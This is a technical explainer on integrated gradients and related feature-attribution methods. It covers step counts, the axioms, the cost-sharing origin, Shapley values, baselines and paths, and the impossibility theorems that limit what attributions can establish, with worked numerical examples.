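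Language models can need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps and found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged at around 500, while a Qwen model needed 1,000. The number can also vary with the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. That makes 73,216 gradient evaluations, so the method can lose much of the speed that makes gradients attractive.

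Restricting the network can remove the numerical error. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built networks for graph data whose logits are polynomials of the input. The slopes along the line are then polynomials of known degree, so a standard integration rule can compute their average exactly from a few points (eight for their four-block network). Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of five benchmarks and rose on the fifth. But the guarantee does not extend to networks with ReLUs or attention, which include most of the models people want to explain.

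### What the gap reveals

The gap between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x′) is the sum of the numerical errors in the individual attributions, so a large gap means that some attributions are wrong. If the gap doesn't shrink as the number of steps m grows, the likely cause is a programming mistake, such as computing the gradients of one score and checking the sum against another.

A small gap is weaker evidence because, as Swain and Singhi point out, positive and negative errors partly cancel in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. For F = x₁² − x₂² + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1, but with a single step the procedure returns 2, −2 and 1. Both sets sum to 1, so the check passes even though the first two attributions are double their correct values.

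The individual attributions and their sum can converge at different speeds. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to separate routes through a network, and compares each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps. The total was within 1% of the true difference at 8 steps, but the sets of highest-ranked routes took longer to settle, with an overlap of over 0.9 on most images at 64 steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models of the Earth system, found the reverse. Its pattern of attributions for Hurricane Laura settled at about 4 steps, while the sum was still changing noticeably. The study measured the pattern by its correlation with the pattern at twice as many steps. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the pattern can appear settled while the sizes of the attributions are still wrong.

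Doubling m and comparing the attributions feature by feature is a better check than the sum alone. But neither check tests the choice of baseline, because every baseline passes both if m is large enough.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that isolates the quality of an attribution. If altering the highest-ranked pixels lowers the score, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural image. Checking whether the attributions fall inside a box drawn around the object is no better, because a classifier may legitimately use the background. In one of their examples, the attributions for a cabbage butterfly include the leaf under it.

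The table below lists the axioms for an attribution method A, where Aᵢ(F) is the attribution of feature i for a fixed input x and baseline x′.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature's attribution is not zero. | If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 |
| Sensitivity (b) | If the score never depends on a feature, its attribution is zero. | If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(F) = 0 |
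| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) for all i |
| Linearity | The attributions of a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. | Aᵢ(aF + bG) = a·Aᵢ(F) + b·Aᵢ(G) |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference in score between input and baseline. | Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
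| Symmetry preservation | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline have equal attributions. | If swapping zᵢ and zⱼ never changes F(z), xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness, because a feature at its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, so the one feature that changed gets the whole difference in output. Sensitivity (b) holds because a gradient that is always zero has an average of zero. Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function. For the two differently built networks to which DeepLIFT gives different attributions, integrated gradients gives the same ones, 1.5 and −0.5.

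Linearity holds because taking gradients and averaging are both linear operations. This is useful for language models, where subtracting the attributions for the "Rome" logit from those for the "Paris" logit gives the attributions for the difference between the two logits. Adding or subtracting logit attributions does not give the attributions for a probability, because the softmax is not linear.

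Symmetry preservation depends on the straight line from the baseline to the input. If two features share the same starting and ending values, they are equal at every point on that line, so a function that treats them alike has equal slopes in both, and they receive equal attributions. The other five axioms also hold for other paths. Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to argue that the straight line is the right choice, and later work disputed and repaired their argument.

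Sensitivity (a) guarantees a feature nonzero attribution only when no other feature differs from the baseline, which almost never happens with an image or a sentence. When many features differ, one that the output depends on can still receive zero attribution.

### The origin in cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients is the same calculation as a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for cost sharing, the economic problem of dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. The network's score corresponds to the cost, the features to the participants' demands, and the baseline to zero demand.

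Suppose two towns share a water plant that costs (x₁ + x₂)² to run, and need 1 and 3 units of water. The cost is 16. At full demand, one more unit would cost about 8, but charging both towns that price for every unit, which corresponds to gradient times input, would collect 32, twice the cost. The Aumann–Shapley rule instead charges the average cost of one more unit as both demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size. That average is 4, so the towns pay 4 and 12, which covers the cost exactly.

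The two towns pay in proportion to the water they use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list this as a further axiom, proportionality, for cases where the cost depends only on the total. They concede that it makes more sense for shared costs than for neural networks. Unlike units of water used by different towns, pixels in different corners of an image are rarely interchangeable.

### Comparison with Shapley values

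The Shapley value, from earlier work by the same Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among participants who are either present or absent. Applied to features, it works like this:

1. Start from the baseline and put the features in some order.
2. Switch them one at a time from their baseline value to their input value, and record how much the score changes at each switch.
3. Repeat for all n! possible orders, and give each feature the average of its changes.

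Shapley values also satisfy all six axioms in the table, so the axioms alone can't be used to choose between Shapley values and integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods can give different attributions for F = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1.

On the straight line, the point at position α is (α, 3α). The first number is always the smaller one, so the slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch. If x₁ switches first, the score stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ then raises it to 1. If x₂ switches first, the score stays at 0 until x₁ raises it to 1. Each input therefore gets ½.

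A factory that needs one engine and one body per car can build min(x₁, x₂) cars from x₁ engines and x₂ bodies. With one engine and three bodies, it builds one car. Integrated gradients increases both supplies together from zero, in the ratio 1 to 3. Engines are always scarcer along this path, and an extra body never helps, so engines get all the credit. The Shapley value instead adds each supply all at once and averages over the two possible orders. Production becomes possible only when the second supply is added, so engines and bodies each get half the credit.

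Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients is the better guide to which part the factory should order next, but a small change in the inputs can shift its entire attribution from one input to the other. It assigns everything to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and everything to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 in both cases. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each input at both points.

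Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a second example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both inputs equal to 2 and a zero baseline. The Shapley value splits the output equally because the output is zero if either input is zero. Integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 of it. The methods agree when every variable appears only to the first power, as in x₁·x₂ or the study room score.

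They also differ in how much computation they need. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and switching them from baseline to input in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with the 20 to 300 gradient calls that Sundararajan and colleagues report for integrated gradients. The mixtures of input and baseline along the way may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

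### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness alone is a weak requirement. Dividing F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the pixels of an image would satisfy it, whatever the network computes.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, point out that completeness fixes only the signed sum of the attributions, so a large negative attribution can cancel a large positive one. They trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The network's output was nearly constant within each group, but integrated gradients split it between the two coordinates very differently from point to point. At some points, the two attributions were large and had opposite signs.

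They propose also requiring the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the output. This is too strict as a general rule. For F = x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the exact contributions are 3 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 5, but the output changes by 1. Large attributions of opposite sign can be an artefact or a correct description of opposing evidence, and completeness can hold in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

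Completeness also doesn't ensure that a feature's attribution predicts the effect of removing it. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing feature i, with a zero baseline, in nearly the same form as integrated gradients, as xᵢ times an average slope. For removal, the average is taken as xᵢ moves between zero and its value while all other features stay at their input values, whereas for integrated gradients all the features move together. The two averages are the same if the slope in xᵢ does not depend on the other features, but they can differ greatly if it does.

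| Score and input, with a zero baseline | Drop in score after removing x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Both methods' attributions sum to the correct total in every row. In the product, each attribution is half the effect of removing that input. In the second row, integrated gradients assigns nothing to x₂, although removing x₂ reduces the output to zero. In the third row, someone who read the ½ as a prediction would expect removing x₁ to halve the score, but the score would not change.

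## The choice of baseline and path

Integrated gradients explains the difference in score between an input and a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the attributions explain. The path between the two is also a choice. The attributions add up to the same total along every path, but how that total is divided among the input features depends on the path.

### What each baseline asks

A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the network depends on it. A black baseline therefore gives zero attribution to a crow's black feathers, as a white baseline does to a swan's white ones. Averaging the attributions from both baselines doesn't fully solve the problem, because in a linear model the average equals the attribution from a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero.

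The common baselines pose different questions:

| Baseline | Question the attributions answer | Features that always get zero |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros, such as a black image | Why does this input score differently from a black image? | Black pixels |
| Blurred copy of the input | What did the fine detail add? | Pixels in even areas, which blurring leaves unchanged |
| Mean of the data | Why does this input score differently from the average input? | Features at their average value |
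| Samples from the data | Why does this input's score differ from the average score? | Only features whose value matches every sample |

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero baseline, arguing that people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero. They also show that an object detector still draws boxes and returns class scores for a black image. Attributions from a black baseline therefore explain only how the output differs from those boxes and scores, not the boxes and scores themselves.

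Expected gradients uses samples from the data. It computes integrated gradients from many baselines x′ and averages the results:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Expected gradients produces attributions that add up to F(x) minus the average of F over the data, which can differ from F at the average input. Suppose F(x) = x², with half the data at −1 and half at 1. The average input is 0, so integrated gradients with that baseline gives an input of 0 an attribution of 0. Expected gradients gives it −1, because F(0) = 0 and the average of F over the data is 1.

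*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes this averaging as a way to depend less on any single baseline. Averaging requires more gradients, and it doesn't avoid unnatural inputs, since the point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure of both.

The baseline can also determine whether a feature receives any attribution. For max(x₁, x₂) at (2, ½), x₂ is the smaller number everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) after the starting point, so x₁ gets an attribution of 2 and x₂ gets 0. *IG2* (2024) raises this problem and proposes a counterfactual baseline, (0, 1) in its example, together with a new path. Even on a straight line, starting from (0, 1) changes the attributions to 1.2 for x₁ and −0.2 for x₂, because x₂ is the larger number for the first 40% of the way.

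In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues compared heatmaps with regions that people had marked, and no baseline did best on every dataset. Their measure is 0.5 for a random ranking of pixels and 1 for a perfect match. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 averaged over two random ones. On 165 retinal photographs, the black baseline scored higher, at 0.833 compared with 0.791 for random.

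### Flat stretches of the path

Integrated gradients includes gradients from the whole path, even the part where the score is flat, and the gradients there can be large. Suppose two features each increase by 1 along a stretch of the path where their slopes are 5 and −5. The score doesn't change because the two effects cancel, but the stretch adds 5 to one feature's attribution and −5 to the other's without violating completeness.

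Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters. They cut the path at the first point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and computed the attributions from each part separately. The late part contributes only 10% of the total by construction. Its individual attributions were nevertheless larger than those of the early part in all three classifiers, averaged over 2,500 ImageNet images:

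| Classifier | Average position of the cut (0 = baseline, 1 = input) | Size of the late attributions relative to the early ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

Size here means the square root of the sum of squared attributions. For Inception-v3, the complete map also resembled the late part (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the early part (0.63). The heatmap can therefore come mostly from a range in which the score barely changes.

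Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing the full map with one that keeps only the early part. They tested each map's pixel ranking by setting the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels to zero separately, then measuring the gap between the two effects on the output. On Inception-v3, the early part scored 0.284, the full map 0.249 and the late part 0.157, which is modest evidence for the early part. The test and the attributions both use a zero baseline, so the test can't show whether zero was a good choice.

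It follows from the formula that dropping the late part of the path leaves exactly the integrated gradients of the image at the cut. For Inception-v3, that image has on average 28% of the original's contrast with the baseline. If the network relies on different pixels at full contrast, the early attributions miss them.

### Guided paths

Kapishnikov and colleagues place much of the blame for noisy maps on the straight line itself, which passes through regions where irrelevant pixels have large slopes. The slopes at different points on the line tend to be correlated, so their effects don't cancel out. Guided integrated gradients chooses a path that tries to avoid those regions:

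1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels part of the way towards their input values.
4. Add each pixel's slope times its movement to its attribution.
5. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The attributions still add up to the difference in score, but the greedy order can give zero attribution to a feature that affects the output. For F = x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁ starts with a slope of 1 and x₂ with a slope of 0, so x₂ moves first and gets an attribution of 0. Then x₁ moves with a slope of 2 and gets the whole output of 2, even though removing x₂ would lower the output from 2 to 1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

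Linearity also fails, because the path depends on the score. Adding 2x₂ to F should add 2 to x₂'s attribution and leave x₁'s unchanged, making both 2. But x₁ now moves first, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 3. For a language model, subtracting the guided attributions for "Rome" from those for "Paris" may not give the attributions for the difference between the two logits.

A guided path can wander far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also tried forcing it to rejoin the line at evenly spaced anchor points. With a black baseline, the agreement with human annotations was:

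| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The edge detector uses no information from the network, yet it scores higher than integrated gradients on Open Images. This measure favours any method that highlights objects, whether or not the classifier used them. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which shows the classifier only the highlighted regions and records its probability for the class. With 20 anchors, the guided path scored higher than the straight line on ImageNet (0.546 to 0.499, again with Inception), but only slightly higher on Open Images (0.701 to 0.694). Without anchors, it scored 0.634 on Open Images, below the straight line.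 The evidence supports the anchored version, though its gain varies a lot between datasets.

### Weighting by the rise in score

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, keep the straight line but weight each gradient by how fast the score is changing at that point:

1. Compute the score at 50 evenly spaced points between the baseline and the input.
2. Distribute 50 gradient evaluations among the intervals in proportion to the rise in score.
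3. At each chosen point, compute the gradient and the rate h′(α) at which the score changes along the path.
4. Multiply the gradient by h′(α), so that flat stretches contribute nothing.
5. Average over the path, allowing for the uneven spacing, and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The method violates completeness and linearity even when the score never falls along the path, although Walker and colleagues claim that it keeps the axioms of integrated gradients in that case. In their first example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. The rate h′(α) is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2·½·2 = 2. Doubling the function would quadruple the attribution, because the slope is multiplied in twice. For the same reason, the total can never be negative, even if the input scores lower than the baseline. The attributions can still be used to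 rank features, but not as shares of the score.

The decision-weighted method ranked pixels better than integrated gradients, the early part of the path alone and guided paths on every test, using 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers. One test adds pixels to a blurred image in order of rank and measures how quickly the class probability rises. On ResNet101, the decision-weighted ranking scored 0.592, the guided path 0.547 and integrated gradients 0.498.

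The result may be inflated for two reasons. First, Walker and colleagues ran integrated gradients with 50 steps, which Swain and Singhi's measurements suggest is too few. In a separate comparison, placing the steps where the model's score rises improved integrated gradients' test score from 0.513 to 0.532, and adding the decision weights brought it to 0.586. Second, the test gives credit for pixels that raise the model's probability on a degraded image, and the weights give more influence to gradients from dim images whose score is rising, so a high test score may partly reflect this similarity.

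### Paths proposed in 2026

Methods from 2026 differ on which part of the path to weight more. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws baselines at random from the line between the original baseline and the input, and averages the attributions. It proves that this average equals a single integral with a weight on each gradient. If the baselines are sampled uniformly, the gradient at a fraction α of the way to the input has weight α, so gradients near the input count most. Decision weights suppress those same gradients in a saturated network. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the attribution falls from 1 to ¼, which is the output minus the average output along the path.

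Kamalov and colleagues also prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, their method cuts the variance of the attributions to a third, and they confirm this on three small functions with artificial noise. But the method also shrinks the attributions themselves. For a linear function, it halves them but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attributions. The experiments therefore don't show that the method gives clearer explanations of real networks.

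*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the path using singular value decomposition, which splits the difference between image and baseline into simple patterns and ranks them by how much of the difference each accounts for. The path introduces the largest patterns first, usually the broad shapes, and fine texture later. An overlap setting makes the patterns fade in gradually, and at its maximum the path becomes the straight line from baseline to image.

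This path can give a black pixel a nonzero attribution even when the baseline is black. In a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and one black one, the first pattern raises the black pixel to about 0.4, and the second brings it back to 0. If the slope of the output with respect to that pixel differs between the rise and the fall, the pixel's attribution is not zero.

Kim and colleagues scored the rankings by inserting and deleting pixels and taking the difference between the two results. On ImageNet, higher scores being better, they report:

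| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| From a blurred image to a sharp one | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Coarse-to-fine | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Such tests may favour smooth maps, because deleting a solid patch hides more of an object than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. The coarse-to-fine path also came first in a version of the test that limits how much information the shape of the deleted area reveals, and in a test that retrains the classifier after deletion. This makes it the best supported of the 2026 paths for images. With ResNet18, however, the blurred path did better on photographs of pets and of flowers. In a small trial on text, the method approached the performance of integrated gradients only when a large overlap made the path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues say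 that the mathematics guarantees a good reconstruction of the image but not a faithful explanation.

Martino and Tschiatschek avoid choosing a baseline image at all. Their reference is an output, the prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method works backwards from the input:

1. Draw the shortest route from the current prediction to the uniform one, using a standard distance between probability distributions (the Fisher–Rao distance), and mark waypoints on it. With two classes and a prediction near 100%, the halfway point is about 85% to 15%.
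2. Change the image in small steps so that the classifier's prediction follows the waypoints.
3. Add up the gradients of the target logit along the sequence of images.

The attributions then explain what distinguishes this image from one that leaves the classifier undecided. If the path stops before the prediction becomes uniform, completeness holds relative to the image where it stopped. Paths for two classifiers will usually end at different images, so their attributions don't share a baseline. Across six ImageNet classifiers, Martino and Tschiatschek report the clearest gain on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and competitive results on the other measures.

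### Is the straight line the only right path?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the axioms require a straight path. They claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path, satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn review later work that found counterexamples to both claims.

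An example with F = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) and a zero baseline shows the gap in the first step. Moving x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of 0 and 1, and the reverse order gives 1 and 0. Twice the first result minus the second is −1 and 2. This satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The remaining methods are weighted averages over paths on which no feature moves backwards, and they include Shapley values.

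Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas gave counterexamples to the second step in 2021. Symmetry restricts a path only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve otherwise. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), for example, the path could be x₁ = 2α², x₂ = 3α. This path gives attributions of 4 and 2, while the straight line gives 3 and 3.

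Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair this step with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A change of units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones, provided every feature differs between them, so the path must have the same shape for every such input. After rescaling, all features have the same baseline and input values, and symmetry forces them to move together along the path. This proves that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies affine scale invariance and symmetry among those that use a single path without backward movement. Shapley values also satisfy both axioms, and the theorem excludes them only because they average over many paths.

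Other theorems in the same paper replace the assumption of a single path with another axiom. One uses proportionality, the rule borrowed from cost sharing. Another uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not greater either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and that the extra axioms indicate where integrated gradients is preferable. The theorem based on proportionality, for example, supports using integrated gradients only if the user has a reason to want proportionality.

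For hidden layers, a separate argument for the straight path comes from changes of coordinates. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, which researchers can describe with any set of axes. If one axis points straight from the baseline to the activation, the vector differs from the baseline only along that axis, so that axis should get all the credit. Only the straight path guarantees this for every function, because any other path moves temporarily along the remaining axes and, for some functions, gives them credit too. Shapley values fail the requirement because they switch one coordinate at a time, so the result depends on the choice of axes.

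The argument depends on the premise that no axes are special, but pixels are natural units for an image, and a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The requirement also has the awkward result that, for a single input, the direction that mattered is always the direction of the activation itself. Some researchers doubt that attributions need to add up, or see no reason to care about the network's slope at the baseline. Without completeness, the proofs that rely on it no longer single out the straight line. Even someone who accepts every axiom still has to choose the baseline, because the theorems hold equally for a black image and a white one.

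## What complete and linear attributions cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, one cannot in general infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the score, or from a zero that the feature makes no difference. Users often make both inferences. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and so does SHAP, which computes Shapley values by replacing absent features with values drawn from the data.

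### The question as a hypothesis test

Take an input x, one of its features and a small radius δ. The user wants to know how the score behaves when that feature moves by up to δ while the others stay fixed, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". A test is any rule that looks at the attributions and rejects the first answer with some probability. Bilodeau and colleagues grade the test with two numbers:

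- Specificity: the lowest probability, among all models where the first answer is true, that the test keeps it.
- Sensitivity: the lowest probability, among all models where the second answer is true, that the test rejects the first.

A perfect test scores 1 on both, for a total of 2. A coin flip scores ½ on both, and a rule that always answers "it rises" scores 1 and 0, so each has a total of 1, as does any fixed rule that ignores the model. According to the theorem, no test based on complete and linear attributions can have a total above 1.

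The theorem requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values around x and that the baseline puts some weight outside the radius δ. The proof could be adapted to features with more than a few distinct values, but it does not cover features that are only present or absent. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in either candidate way near x and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of modest size meet this condition.

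### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

If the score depends on a single feature z, completeness fixes the attribution at F(x) − F(x′). The slope at x does not enter into it. With the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, four simple functions show the consequences:

| F(z) | Attribution of z | Effect of a small increase in z, for z between 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | Raises the score |
| min(1.5z, 2 − z) | 1 | Lowers the score |
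| min(1.25z, 1) | 1 | None |
| max(1 − 0.25z, z) | 0 | Raises the score |

The second function equals 1.5z − 2.5·ReLU(z − 0.8), so a single ReLU is enough to reverse the behaviour near the input. The function rises more steeply from the baseline, which makes up for its fall near 1.

For a model with several features, the proof uses a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. By linearity, each feature then gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For SHAP, the average of F over the data replaces F(0), and the proof adjusts the function's slope in a region outside the radius δ that contains some of the data, so that the average has the required value.

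If a rising model and a falling model have the same attributions, the test must reject "it rises" with the same probability r for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, so their sum is at most 1.

An ordinary gradient does distinguish the first two functions in the table, because their slopes at 1 are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient is reliable in a small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods fail in neighbourhoods of any size. But how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. For any fixed radius, some differentiable function is flat at x but rises within that radius, so the gradient isn't guaranteed to be reliable there for all differentiable functions either.

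### What this implies for trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case. A single misleading pair of models brings the total down to 1, even if the test works for every network that training produces. It therefore rules out a guarantee based on the axioms alone, but does not show how often attributions mislead in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the functions a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at 1. They conclude that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases. Their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition, and the bound can fail without it. For n = 2, the signs disagree 31% of the time when the baseline is split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, but only about 2% of the time when it is always 0.8.

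For evidence on trained networks, they used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each with different random seeds. The image classifiers reached average accuracies of 80% to 99%. On 20 test inputs per network, the experiment moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. The attributions then had to answer two questions:

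- Recourse: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it? The test answers yes if the attribution is above a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases? The test uses the size of the attribution and ignores its sign.

Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random. Results were similar for movements between 1% and 50% of the range.

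Part of the failure on recourse comes from the test itself. For a linear function, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope whenever the input lies below the baseline. With F = 2z, input −1 and baseline 0, the attribution is −2, although raising z raises the score. In the tabular experiments, one of the two baselines for integrated gradients was the mean of the data, so many inputs lay below it. The other set every feature to its minimum, which avoids the reversal, and it generally did better. SHAP also measures from an average. Dividing each attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value would correct the sign for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule to match published applications, so the experiment is a fair warning about common practice but weaker evidence about how much information the attributions contain. The theorem covers every possible rule,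 including the corrected one.

We can conclude little about complete and linear methods in particular from the image results, because the gradient failed too. Each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel may affect the output too little for any method to rank pixels reliably.

### Restrictions that restore some information

Dividing an integrated gradients attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the average slope in feature i along the path. For linear models, this corrected attribution is exactly the slope. For other models, limiting the curvature helps. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the average slope differs from the slope at the input by at most ½·M·‖x − x′‖. In one dimension, with the input at distance 1 from the baseline, an attribution of 1 guarantees a rising score whenever M is below 2. For an image and a black baseline, the distance is usually so large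 that the bound is of little use. Limiting how steep a model can be does not help in general, and none of the functions in the table has a slope above 1.5.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite the theorem as support for a broader conjecture, that useful explanations at every input are possible only for simple models. They start from the set of functions that the model could be, given its prediction at x. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to one that is less able to fit random labels. By this definition:

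- Gradients are informative if the model's slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate, but not if the model can be any differentiable function.
- SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points in the definition, but not for trees of unlimited depth.
- A gradient also becomes informative if the developer guarantees how slowly it changes within a stated distance of x, provided the model's slopes are bounded.

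The definition concerns knowledge of the model as a whole, so a gradient can count as uninformative even though it gives the exact slope at x, which may be all the user wants to know. Günther and colleagues add that integrated gradients might behave differently from ordinary gradients because the integration path covers a larger region.

An attribution method can also avoid the theorem by giving up the axioms. Arora and colleagues show that their method for language models is neither complete nor linear in this setting, because it only compares scores with one another. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the method's results, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but that doesn't guarantee that users can answer their question from the scores.

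### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 matters, the user can randomly sample values between its current value and 0.05 above it and check whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most 1 per unit of input, and does change by 0.01 somewhere in the interval, it must differ from its original value on at least a fifth of the interval. The chance that eleven random samples all miss that part is less than 9%, since 0.8¹¹ is about 0.086. If the feature has no effect, the test never gives a false positive.

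The number of model evaluations that direct queries require grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which users rarely know for a trained network. Direct queries are therefore most practical for a few features that the user already suspects, and attributions can still help the user choose those features.

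### A shift shared by all the logits

A different problem arises when the target score is a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The softmax computes the probability of class i as

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

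and the addition multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g), which cancels. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are x₁ and x₂, and these are the only two candidates. Adding 5x₃ to both makes x₃ the feature with the largest slope in each logit, although no change to x₃ ever affects a probability. Taking the difference removes the shift:

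(f_Paris + g) − (f_Rome + g) = f_Paris − f_Rome.

Because integrated gradients is linear, g also cancels if the user attributes the difference between logits. Implementation invariance does not guarantee matching attributions for a single logit, because the two versions of that logit are different functions.

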